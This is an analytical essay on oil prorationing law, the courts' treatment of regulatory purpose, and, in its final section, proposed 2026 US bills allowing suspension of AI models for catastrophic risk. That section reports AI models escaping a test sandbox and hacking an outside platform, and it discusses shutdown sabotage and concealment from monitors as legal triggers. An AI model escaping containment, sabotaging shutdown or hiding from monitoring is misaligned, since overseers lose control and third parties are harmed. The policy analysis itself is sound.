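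The Yates oil field came close to testing the idea. Six firms were operating there in 1927, and one owned 71 percent of the wells. Within two months of the discovery, they agreed privately to restrict output. By early 1928 the field had tanks for only 783,000 barrels. The neighbouring Hendrick field was smaller but had no such agreement, and it soon had tanks for nearly 11 million. The Yates firms may have wanted to support the price as well as protect the reservoir, but they avoided most of the storage that made surface losses likely.

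Few fields could copy them in the early 1930s. Before owners could pool their interests, they had to agree on what each tract was worth, and nobody could reliably estimate how much oil lay under it or how much would drain away. According to Libecap and Wiggins, only 12 of some 3,000 American fields were fully unitised by 1947. It would be unfair to condemn the 1931 orders for leaving out a remedy that owners could rarely agree on. That defence became weaker over time, because by 1973, 21 states could force a pool into a unit once a large majority of its owners, generally 60 to 80 percent, had agreed to a plan.

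### The best case for limiting output to demand

H. B. Fell, an independent oil operator, gives the fullest defence of market-demand limits in *Oil for Today and for Tomorrow* (1952), from the Interstate Oil Compact Commission, an association of oil-producing states. His main example is the Texas Panhandle before the *Danciger* suit. He reports that its wells could together produce 80,000 barrels a day without physical waste if every owner produced at an even rate. The damage began when buyers left and only some of the wells kept running.

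When the commission halved the allowable to 40,000 barrels to match the remaining demand, buyers had to spread their purchases over more wells. Suppose, for illustration, that the field had 1,000 equal wells. With a cap of 80,000 barrels, each could produce 80, so buyers could get their 40,000 from 500 wells and ignore the rest. With a cap of 40,000, each could produce only 40, so buyers had to connect to all 1,000. Fell reports that buyers did connect to all the wells. The unequal withdrawals and the waste that came with them stopped.

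This argument is much better than the general claim that gluts are wasteful. It explains why a commission might set a cap exactly at demand, even when that is well below the efficient rate, and why small producers without pipelines wanted such a cap. McDonald agreed that independents had lost unsold oil in makeshift storage and that the cap protected them from buyers who favoured their own wells.

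But the argument is about a field where some owners have buyers and others do not. It does not apply to a field with one owner, like Conoco-Driscoll, and does not justify dividing demand among pools hundreds of miles apart. Ratable taking would have dealt with the Panhandle problem more directly, if the commission had been able to impose it on the buyers. Unit operation would also have dealt with it, because owners of idle wells would still have been paid.

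Fell also denied that the limits fixed prices. He reasoned that oil in a reservoir should hold down the price about as much as oil in a tank, because it can reach the market as soon as someone opens a valve. That would be true if the owner were free to open the valve, but the cap forbids it, whereas the owner of a full tank can sell right away. Fell conceded that any limit on production may affect price "incidentally", but he thought the result was a steadier market rather than a fixed price.

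Field histories give defenders some further support. Libecap and Wiggins cite Zimmermann's comparison of 20 fields in four states. After fifteen years, the ten fields discovered before formal regulation were producing an average of 8.6 percent of their peak output, and the ten discovered afterwards were producing 73.9 percent. The regulated fields declined more slowly, but it is harder to tell how much more oil they yielded, because a cap also lowers the peak. A field that peaks at 100 barrels a day and produces 9 in its fifteenth year has a ratio of 9 percent. If a cap held the same field to 12 barrels a day and it still produced 9 in that year, the ratio would be 75 percent. These ratios don't show whether the field would yield more oil in total with the cap or without it.

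### Texas in 2020

Texas had not prorated oil since 1972. As the pandemic cut world oil demand by a fifth or more, two large producers, Pioneer and Parsley, asked the Railroad Commission on March 30, 2020, to consider limits again. According to Reed Smith's *Oil companies urge the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2020), they said that waste was imminent and that producers were already shutting wells in an uncoordinated way. The statute supported their claim, since it still listed output above reasonable market demand as waste.

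The companies were open about their interest in the price. *Proration Hearing* (Sheffield, 2020), the slides that Pioneer's chief executive presented in April, listed preventing waste and "pricing support to protect our industry" among the benefits of a cap. Sheffield also revived the old point about small producers with poor access to the market. Todd Staples of the Texas Oil & Gas Association, a trade group, replied that no waste was occurring because producers were cutting back on their own. The two men were using different definitions of waste. Texas was probably producing more than buyers wanted, which the statute counted as waste, but a producer who shuts a well for lack of a buyer is not physically wasting oil.

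Commissioner Ryan Sitton then drafted an order, which Baker McKenzie's *Impressions from the Texas Railroad Commission’s historic 5 May 2020 decision* (2020) summarises. It would have cut Texas output by 20 percent, about a million barrels a day, until world demand passed 85 million barrels a day. Operators producing less than 1,000 barrels a day would have been exempt. The order would have taken effect only if other states and countries cut their output by 4 million barrels a day.

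That condition reveals more about the draft's purpose than any other part of it. If the worry was that Texas tanks would overflow, a Texas cut was most needed when nobody else was cutting, yet the draft required Texas to act only when others had already reduced the surplus. The condition makes sense for a price measure. James LeBas, a consultant whose clients included Staples's association, calculated that a 20 percent cut in Texas would remove only 1 percent of world production, which other producers could easily replace. Unless others joined in, Texas would have given up sales for almost no rise in price.

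The rest of the draft also looks more like a price limit than a conservation limit. The 20 percent figure matched the fall in world demand that Pioneer cited, and it applied statewide, whatever the conditions in each reservoir. The exemption depended on the size of the firm, which is a poor guide to whether stopping would damage a particular well. S&P Global noted that many of the small private producers who supported the cuts would have been exempt from them, while ExxonMobil, Chevron and most other big Texas producers opposed them.

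The evidence on storage was mixed. Pioneer expected American tanks to fill in May, but the American Petroleum Institute (API), another trade group, told the commission that this was not inevitable. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Christian Votes No on Proration* (2020), 19 refineries and 70 pipeline systems reported a combined 71 million barrels or so of unfilled room in early May. A surplus of a million barrels a day, the size of the proposed cut, would have taken about 71 days to fill it. This estimate is rough because oil from elsewhere could use the same tanks, but it does not suggest that oil was about to spill for lack of storage.

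Some witnesses proposed a narrower measure. Texas producers were flaring (burning off) gas that they had no pipeline to carry, and the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Texas Railroad Commission executives hold hearing explore production quotas* reported that more than 16 witnesses favoured stricter flaring limits. North Dakota already had such a rule, which the Sierra Club quoted in its slides for the hearing. If operators missed the state's gas-capture targets while producing at the maximum efficient rate, the wells concerned could produce only 200 barrels of oil a day, or 100 if they captured less than 60 percent of their gas. An operator could avoid this cap by capturing the gas, whereas Continental could not avoid its limit in 1941 by cutting waste, because it was wasting nothing.

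But flaring limits would have prevented a different loss from the one Pioneer described, and they too could be used to support prices. According to the journal, they would probably be lawful under the conservation statute and would avoid conflict with another Texas law, which forbids the state to fix prices. A producer who mainly wanted less oil on the market had good reason to support them.

The commission voted two to one on May 5 to dismiss the request. The Texas Tribune's *Texas agency won't cut oil production despite cratering prices* reports that Chairman Wayne Christian appealed to free-market principles and that Christi Craddick had warned of lawsuits. Sitton dissented, complaining that his colleagues had never properly determined whether waste was occurring. Christian thought the long hearings had given them ample opportunity to do so. Because the commission issued no order, no court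 had to decide whether the statute's broad definition of waste could support a cut plainly tied to the world market.

### Oklahoma in 2020

Oklahoma's Corporation Commission instead ruled on April 22 that operators could temporarily close, or "shut in", wells where they judged it necessary "to prevent economic waste". One producer had testified that he was losing $200,000 a month on about 600 wells, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oklahoma regulators clear way for voluntary shut-ins, will consider mandatory cuts* (2020). He kept them running because many oil leases end if production stops.

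"Economic waste" here meant a loss to the operator from selling oil for less than it cost to produce. This is close to the meaning the Texas Court of Civil Appeals gave the phrase in 1932, but quite different from Hutcheson's, which was a fall in the market price. The commission made no finding that any particular well was causing waste. The law firm Conner & Winters, in *The Oklahoma Corporation Commission's Public Declaration of Waste* (2020), doubted that the order achieved much, since operators could already close their wells and the order expressly left them bound by their leases.

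An alliance of Oklahoma producers also asked for mandatory prorationing, which the commission did not impose. Commissioner Dana Murphy pointed out that closing a well could cost an operator more than selling at a loss for a while. According to the journal, one reason is that a shutdown can upset the pressure in fields where operators inject water to keep oil moving. A compulsory cut to prevent economic waste could therefore have caused physical waste, while the voluntary order let operators keep those wells running.

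## What courts have required of a stated purpose since 1934

In 1932 Oklahoma had to defend its oil output limits as conservation, because a state could fix prices only in a business "affected with a public interest". The U.S. Supreme Court dropped that restriction in 1934, in the case of Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, New York, who had been convicted of selling milk below the state's minimum price. The state's Milk Control Board had set the price at nine cents a quart, and Nebbia had sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving the bread away.

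New York's legislature had investigated the milk trade for nearly a year before creating the board. Its committee heard 254 witnesses and concluded that farmers were selling milk for less than it cost to produce, and that farmers who lost money for long enough might take less care to keep the milk clean.

In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a grocer's conviction for selling milk below the state's minimum price. Justice Roberts wrote that price control was not limited to a closed class of businesses, and that the phrase "affected with a public interest" meant only that a state had an adequate reason to regulate. Price control was unconstitutional only if it was "arbitrary, discriminatory, or demonstrably irrelevant" to a policy the legislature was free to adopt.

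Roberts wrote in *Nebbia* that a state could justify fixing prices if competition failed to protect consumers, produced waste harmful to the public, threatened the supply of something people needed, or threatened to destroy the industry. Oil producers could have claimed most of these in 1931. Under *Nebbia*, Oklahoma could have openly defended even the price floor in section 2 of its 1915 act, and Justice Butler would not have needed to find that the state's orders had no effect on the price.

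A state still needed a public reason. Roberts wrote of "an honest effort" to correct the harm and required a "real and substantial relation" between the measure and its object. A judge who took those words literally could still have examined the evidence of purpose as closely as Hutcheson did in Texas, but later decisions made that much harder.

### Rational-basis review

Under rational-basis review, the lenient modern test, an economic regulation stands if it could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose. *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) helped establish this test. The Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping across state lines skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat, presuming that Congress had a rational basis for it. Justice Stone suggested in a footnote that some other kinds of law might need closer review. In *St. Joseph Abbey, et al v. Paul Castille, et al*, a federal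 appeals court opinion, Higginbotham (2013) describes the footnote as a retreat from aggressive review of business regulation, while review of laws affecting personal liberty became stricter.

In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court deferred to a legislature about as much as it ever has. An Oklahoma law forbade opticians to fit or replace lenses without a prescription from an ophthalmologist or optometrist, even when an optician could easily copy the old lens. The law plainly sent business to the people who wrote prescriptions. The Court upheld it because the legislature might have thought that some customers would benefit from seeing a doctor. The state did not have to show that legislators had voted for the law for this reason.

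The company had the burden of proof in *Champlin* too, but Butler could point to findings about pressure, pipelines and storage in a particular field. The modern test does not require the government to produce such evidence. A challenger has to disprove every reason anyone can reasonably think of, including ones the state's lawyers think of after the lawsuit begins.

### A minimum gas price as conservation

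Oklahoma soon tried setting a price openly. In the Guymon-Hugoton gas field, the pipeline company Cities Service controlled 236 of about 300 wells. A neighbouring producer, Peerless, had about 100,000 acres but no pipeline. Pressure was lower under the Cities Service wells, so gas flowed towards them from under Peerless's land even while Peerless's wells produced nothing.

Cities Service offered 4 cents per thousand cubic feet if Peerless committed all the gas from its acreage for the life of its leases. Peerless went to the Corporation Commission instead. The commission set a minimum price of 7 cents for the whole field and ordered Cities Service to buy from Peerless at that price.

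Existing prices in the field ran from 3.6 to 5 cents, so the order clearly raised them. The commission defended the order as a conservation measure. There was evidence that the gas was worth more than 10 cents at the well, judged by what other fuels cost for the same heat. Witnesses said that low prices encouraged inferior uses, discouraged exploration and led owners to abandon wells that still had recoverable gas. Defenders of oil prorationing had also argued that low prices led to abandoned wells.

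In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cities Service Co. v. Peerless Co.* (1950), Justice Clark called Cities Service's due process and equal protection objections "virtually without substance". He wrote that a state could act against economic as well as physical waste, and that a price order was lawful if it had a substantial relation to a legitimate end. The Court would not consider whether a less extensive measure might have been enough. It also considered it irrelevant that some private producers would gain a good deal from the order.

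Butler had left open whether a state could limit production to prevent economic waste alone. *Peerless* came close to settling the question, but the commission had found that low prices were also leading to physical waste, and Clark relied on both findings.

Minimum prices of this kind did not last long. In 1955 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Oklahoma could not set a minimum price for gas sold to interstate pipelines after production and gathering, because only the Federal Power Commission could regulate those sales. The constitutional holding in *Peerless* still stood, since Cities Service had never argued in that case that the order conflicted with the federal gas statute.

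### The Panhandle gas order

Thirteen years before *Peerless*, the Court had struck down a similar arrangement in Texas. The Texas Panhandle contained the country's largest natural gas field. Companies there had built pipelines to cities as far away as Chicago and Denver, and most of these companies carried only gas from their own wells. Other owners had 301 wells and about a fifth of the proven reserves of sweet gas, the kind fit for heating and lighting, but they had no pipeline, and few people lived nearby to buy their gas.

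For a time Texas let these owners extract a little gasoline from their gas and blow the rest into the air, along with 97 percent of its fuel value. In 1935 the legislature banned the practice, which left them with almost nothing they could lawfully sell. That December the Railroad Commission capped the field's output at market demand and divided the total among all the wells:

well's allowable = ½ × demand × (well's acreage ÷ total acreage) + ½ × demand × (well's potential ÷ total potential)

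Suppose, using invented figures, that the pipeline companies have contracts for the entire demand of 100 million cubic feet a day, and that their wells account for 80 percent of the acreage and 60 percent of the potential. The formula allows them 40 million for acreage and 30 million for potential. They must buy the other 30 million from their neighbours, although their own wells could easily produce that much.

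The companies conceded that a cap at market demand was a proper conservation measure, but objected that the commission was using this one to divide up their customers. The trial court agreed, after finding that the companies had never wasted gas and that fulfilling their contracts would not reduce the amount of gas ultimately recovered from the field.

The evidence on correlative rights was even worse for the commission. In the western part of the field, the pipeline companies owned 56 percent of the reserves but had taken only about 12 percent of the gas produced. Heavy production elsewhere had lowered the pressure, so gas was draining from the companies' land towards the owners the order was meant to help. Cutting the companies' output would have increased their losses.

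In *Thompson v. Consolidated Gas Utilities Corp.* (1937), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held the order void. Justice Brandeis presumed that facts existed to justify it, as courts do for an agency's orders, but found that the companies had proved otherwise. He knew of "no more glaring instance" of taking one man's property and giving it to another. Five years earlier, Brandeis had dissented in favour of Oklahoma's ice-licensing law, so he was not hostile to state limits on competition.

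His reasoning still allowed ordinary prorationing. If the order had really prevented waste or undue drainage, he wrote, it would not have mattered that other producers gained from it, but this order did neither. The order's history also counted against it. In 1931 Texas had passed a law that directly ordered pipeline companies to buy their neighbours' gas, and a federal court had struck it down. Brandeis thought the new order did the same thing indirectly.

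In *MacMillan*, Hutcheson had held only that the Texas legislature had not authorised the commission's cap, so the legislature could fix that by passing a new statute. Brandeis was unsure whether the 1935 act authorised the gas order. He assumed it did and held the order unconstitutional anyway, so no change in the statute could have saved it.

The orders in *Thompson* and *Peerless* both made a pipeline owner buy gas from a producer who had no outlet, but the cases can be reconciled because the gas was moving in opposite directions. In *Peerless*, Cities Service was draining gas from its neighbour in Oklahoma, so a forced purchase could protect correlative rights. In *Thompson*, the pipeline companies in the Texas Panhandle were losing gas to their neighbours, so a forced purchase could not protect those rights.

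Later courts have kept the rule against transfers that serve only a private party, but they accept many public purposes for a transfer. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court cited *Thompson* for this rule, then let Hawaii transfer land from large owners to their tenants to break up concentrated ownership. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Court allowed a city to take homes for a development plan, but said that a city may not use a public purpose as a pretext for a private benefit.

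### The Rowan and Nichols cases

Three years after *Thompson*, the Court discouraged judges from testing prorationing orders as closely as that case might have encouraged them to. The Rowan & Nichols Oil Company had wells in the deep, rich middle of the East Texas field. The 1938 order limited each well to about 22 barrels a day, hardly more than the 20 allowed to the weakest wells. The company said its neighbours were draining its oil as a result, and two lower courts agreed.

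The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co.* (1940), in an opinion by Justice Frankfurter. Engineers disagreed about how much oil lay under each tract and which way it was moving. The commission's experts said that Rowan & Nichols's preferred formula, based on the oil under its land, would give the company more than its fair share, because oil was already migrating towards its wells from the west. Frankfurter thought it presumptuous for judges to choose between the experts. He wrote that federal courts should not substitute their own judgement for the commission's "even in the face of convincing proof" that another result would have been better.

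The commission had meanwhile issued a new order, which took account of pressure and sand quality as well as each well's potential. It raised the output of the lease in dispute from 154 barrels a day to 260. The company sued again and, as before, won in the trial court but lost in the Supreme Court. Frankfurter noted in 1941 that one of the company's experts had put the field's remaining oil at 3.18 billion barrels, a billion more than the expert had estimated a year earlier in another case.

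By Frankfurter's figures, the 20-barrel minimum took up 98 percent of the field's output under the first order and 75 percent under the second. This was close to dividing output equally among wells, which Hutcheson had blocked in 1932. Frankfurter accepted the commission's reasons for the minimum, which were that small wells had to produce enough to repay their owners and that faster production at the edges of the field would help owners there who were losing oil to migration.

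Frankfurter distinguished *Thompson* in a footnote, as a case about an order that served neither conservation nor correlative rights. The distinction is fair, because the Rowan & Nichols company conceded that the commission's total was lawful and attacked only how it was divided. But Roberts, the author of *Nebbia*, dissented with Chief Justice Hughes and Justice McReynolds, and identified a real change. The trial judge had made detailed findings that the order was taking the company's oil for others. The Court had accepted findings of that kind over the commission's in *Thompson*, but in *Rowan & Nichols* it would not let the trial court choose its own findings over the commission's.

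Under these cases, a producer could win by proving that an order served no legitimate purpose, but was very unlikely to win with expert evidence that a different limit, or a different division of it, would be fairer. Hutcheson had criticized the 1932 East Texas cap as far below anything the evidence could justify, an argument that would have been unlikely to succeed after 1940. Frankfurter also sent complaints under the Texas prorationing statute to the state courts.

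### Whether protecting an industry is enough by itself

According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, no federal court struck down a state economic regulation under the Due Process Clause after *Nebbia* until 2002. *Thompson* is an exception, unless one counts it as a property law case. But such rulings were certainly rare, and the federal appeals courts still disagree over the question the 2002 case raised.

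Tennessee let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. Nathaniel Craigmiles and several other sellers sued, represented by the Institute for Justice (2002), a law firm that campaigns against licensing rules. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (Boggs 2002), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three nearby states, ruled for the sellers. It held that protecting a particular group from competition was not a legitimate purpose, and it found no other rational purpose behind the rule.

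Two years later the Tenth Circuit upheld a very similar Oklahoma law in *Powers v. Harris*. Two of the three judges thought that protecting a local industry was a legitimate end by itself, and called such protection the "favored pastime" of state and local governments. The third, Judge Tymkovich, voted to uphold the law because he thought it had another public purpose. The Ninth Circuit rejected protection for its own sake as a legitimate end in 2008, but the Second Circuit sided with *Powers* in *Sensational Smiles v. Mullen* (2015), a case about teeth whitening.

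The Fifth Circuit chose a side in *St. Joseph Abbey*. After Hurricane Katrina destroyed the abbey's timber, its monks invested $200,000 in a workshop to sell simple caskets for $1,500 and $2,000. Louisiana's funeral board ordered them to stop. To sell caskets lawfully, the monks would have needed embalming facilities, a parlour for thirty people and a full-time funeral director, whose required training did not cover caskets. Eight of the board's nine members had to come from the funeral trade.

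Higginbotham rejected the argument that protecting funeral directors was a sufficient reason for the law. He read the Supreme Court cases cited in *Powers* as allowing a state to favour an industry only when doing so could serve the general welfare. Without a link to the general welfare, he considered the law a "naked transfer of wealth".

The board's remaining justification was that its rule protected consumers. Higginbotham agreed that a state could supply a reason after adopting a rule, but said the reason could not rest on invented facts. Louisiana did not require anyone to be buried in a casket, set no standards for caskets and let people buy them online from other states. The board's rule therefore gave buyers almost no protection and limited their choice of local sellers.

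Oklahoma lies in the Tenth Circuit and Texas in the Fifth, so the federal appeals courts for the two oil states disagree about economic protection, much as two trial courts did in 1931. The disagreement would probably matter less for oil, because a state that wanted to support the oil price could usually point to lost jobs, abandoned wells or the collapse of an industry, and *Nebbia* treats such reasons as public ones. It matters most for a rule like Louisiana's, where the facts rule out every public benefit the state claims.

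A 2026 case shows how easily a broad purpose can save a law, even in the Fifth Circuit. Texas forbids car manufacturers to sell directly to consumers. Lucid, which makes electric cars and has no independent dealers, sued after the state said it could not sell from its Plano showroom. On September 4, Higginbotham (2026) upheld the ban in *Lucid Group USA, Incorporated v. Monique Johnston*. The three judges were bound by the court's earlier decisions, which had accepted that a state may stop manufacturers from moving into retail and abusing the power this gives them.

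Higginbotham also wrote a separate opinion doubting the result he had just announced, and Chief Judge Elrod wrote another. Bans like the Texas one began because Ford, General Motors and Chrysler could pressure their own dealers or undercut them. Lucid had no dealers, so Higginbotham thought that applying the ban to it only shielded other companies' dealers from a competitor. He also argued that direct sales could lower prices, because a car sold through a dealer may carry two mark-ups instead of one.

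The two judges' doubts are about how broadly a state may describe its purpose. Lucid falls under the purpose of "preventing manufacturers from dominating retail" but not under the narrower one of "protecting dealers from their own manufacturer." The court accepted the broader description, which made it possible to reject protectionism in principle and still uphold a law that two of the three judges thought did nothing for consumers.

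### The purpose of a statute and the purpose of an order

A court applying rational-basis review to a statute does not ask what the legislators' actual reasons were. The practical objections to judging an oil order by its commissioners' motives are stronger for a statute, because legislators may vote for the same bill for dozens of reasons. Evidence that a law benefits a particular group, as the law in *Lee Optical* benefited eye doctors, therefore counts for little as long as a legitimate reason for the law remains possible.

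A federal agency has to give reasons for its action, and courts judge the action by those reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts must set aside arbitrary agency action. They will not uphold an order on a justification that the agency's lawyers thought of later. Judges normally consider only the agency's own record, and they may look beyond that record only after a strong showing of bad faith.

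*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department had made its request after Commerce approached it.

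Chief Justice John Roberts (Owen Roberts wrote *Nebbia*) thought the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have supported adding the citizenship question to the census. Under rational-basis review, that would have ended the case. But he and four other justices held that the stated reason was "contrived" and sent the matter back to the department for a better explanation. The government then dropped the question, with the deadline for printing the forms imminent.

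Roberts also wrote that a court may not reject an official's stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. An oil commissioner who honestly expected a cap to save oil, and also hoped it would raise the price, would pass this test. A commissioner who took the cap's figure from a market quota and then asked engineers to defend it would probably fail. Hutcheson thought the Texas commission had done that in October 1932.

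This rule binds federal agencies. A state commission is subject to its own state's administrative law. If someone challenges the commission's order under the federal Constitution, the court presumes that facts justify the order, as Brandeis did in *Thompson*. So courts could review the same cap closely or very leniently, depending on whether a federal agency, a state agency or a legislature had adopted it.

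The wording of a statute can also make purpose matter. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president take certain economic measures to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs, some of them in response to drug trafficking. In May 2025 the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled in *V.O.S. Selections v. United States* that the trafficking tariffs did not deal with trafficking, because they only put pressure on foreign governments to act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act did not authorise tariffs at all, so it did not have to decide whether they responded to a real emergency.

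State constitutions can also tie a legislature's power to stated purposes. Georgia amended its constitution in 1992 to let the legislature regulate new-car sales despite the usual guarantees of due process and equal protection. Lucid also challenged Georgia's ban on direct sales, and in February 2026 the state's supreme court partly revived its constitutional claims, according to Buchalter's *Lucid Group USA, Inc. v. State* (2026). The law firm Nelson Mullins' *Georgia Supreme Court Examines Constitutional Limits of Direct Sales Ban* explains that the amendment shields the ban from those guarantees only if the legislature enacted it for the purposes the amendment lists. The court did not strike down the ban, but the legislature's reason for passing it now matters in a way it would not under ordinary rational-basis review.

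The federal Constitution no longer requires a limit on oil output that affects prices to be justified as conservation. That justification still matters, because an oil commission has only the powers its legislature has given it. If the statute authorises limits to prevent waste, a producer can still challenge an order by arguing that it has nothing to do with waste.

### What remains of Champlin

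*Champlin*'s central holding, that a state may limit production from a common pool to prevent waste and protect the other owners even if the producer who objects is wasting nothing, is still good law. In 1940 Frankfurter treated *Champlin* as having settled that the Texas prorationing scheme was constitutional, and in 1941 he relied on the same case to call the commission's limits "incontestably valid." Clark also cited it in *Peerless*.

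Since *Nebbia*, a state can admit the effect on price and give a public reason for it. The federal constitutional question therefore no longer depends on Butler's argument that Oklahoma had not fixed prices, and the holding stands even though his inference from the fall to 35 cents is weak. Evidence about prices may still help someone argue that a commission exceeded its statute, or that an order served only private interests, as in *Thompson*.

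Butler answered the interstate commerce claim by calling production a local activity. That reasoning is now outdated, although the result would probably be the same. Clark did not rely on it in *Peerless*, where about 90 percent of the gas went to other states. He asked whether Oklahoma had a legitimate local interest and whether its orders clearly harmed a national one. Congress can also override a state's limits, as it did with state minimum prices for interstate gas.

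The ruling against the receivership penalty also still stands, because it rested on fair warning, not on the old law of prices. The Supreme Court has since relaxed the fair-warning standard somewhat for business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it reasoned that companies can be expected to read the law before acting and can often ask an agency what a rule means. Oklahoma's producers could have asked the Corporation Commission, but its answer would not necessarily have bound a court.

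Later courts have often quoted *Champlin* on when a court may strike down part of a law and keep the rest. When Butler set aside section 2, he wrote that a court may do this if the remainder works on its own, unless the legislature evidently would not have passed the remainder alone. The Supreme Court used that test in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when it struck down Congress's power to veto certain immigration decisions and left the rest of the statute in place.

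## Catastrophic risk as the ground for a limit on AI training

No federal statute expressly lets the government halt the training of an AI model because the model might be dangerous. In 2026 members of Congress proposed four bills that would grant this power or one close to it. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Democrats and two other Republicans as cosponsors, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day.

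The bill then stalled. The chair of the House Energy Committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance, Faisal (2026) reported in late November in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. None of the competing proposals had reached a floor vote either. Even the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

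Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will control both houses of the next one. But a new bill would normally need President Trump's signature, and in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

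### What section 8 counts as a catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to happen in one of these ways:

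- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law about what developers must disclose, has almost the same definition. An overly broad definition matters less there because developers only have to publish more, whereas under section 8 they might have to stop work.

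The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". An imminent danger is usually one that is about to do harm, but here only the risk has to be present. Read literally, the definition already covers a model that might well help a terrorist in three years' time. A court would probably require more, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing and every catastrophic risk would be an emergency.

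The bill also gives no minimum probability. One way to compare risks is by expected deaths:

expected deaths = probability of the incident × number of people it would kill

Suppose one model has a 20 percent chance of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one that kills 10 million. The expected death toll is 12 for the first model and 1,000 for the second. Yet many people would call the first risk "material" and hesitate to call the second one that. Most worries about AI catastrophe are of the second kind, so it matters a lot how a court interprets "material".

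*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, provides some precedent for counting severity. The federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a less likely harm can still be a danger if it is bad enough. The same court would hear appeals over section 8 orders.

### How long an order could last, and whether it covers training

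The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The order lasts 90 days, so the first suspension could run for up to 135 days. The Secretary may renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

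Section 8 applies to a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". The bill does not define development, but in ordinary usage the word includes training. A developer could argue that section 8 does not cover training, because the bill lists development and training separately elsewhere, such as in its definition of development spending. That argument seems weak, because section 8 also extends an order to models "developed" later by training on the suspended model's outputs.

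The definition of a frontier model causes more trouble. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A model halfway through its first training run may meet neither condition. The government could reply that the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, so its drafters evidently thought a frontier model could exist before training ended. But Hutcheson struck down the *MacMillan* order because the legislature had not authorised it. Adding a sentence to the bill that names unfinished training runs would remove the same doubt here.

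### The other three bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to act after a "covered incident". These include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control.

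The Secretary could order a company to stop running a system, cut off its users or shut it down. This list is not exhaustive, but nothing on it concerns training. The Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, not on a forecast of one. The bill sets no end date for an order.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while OpenAI was testing their cyber capabilities. They then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. In an August interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu cited unauthorised hacks of this kind as a reason to pass the Kill Switch Act within the year.

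The Kill Switch Act might not cover that breach. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that its models were taking a structured test. The government would answer that the test ended when the models left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the breach by trying to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

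Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill did not yet have a number when they unveiled it on September 23, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

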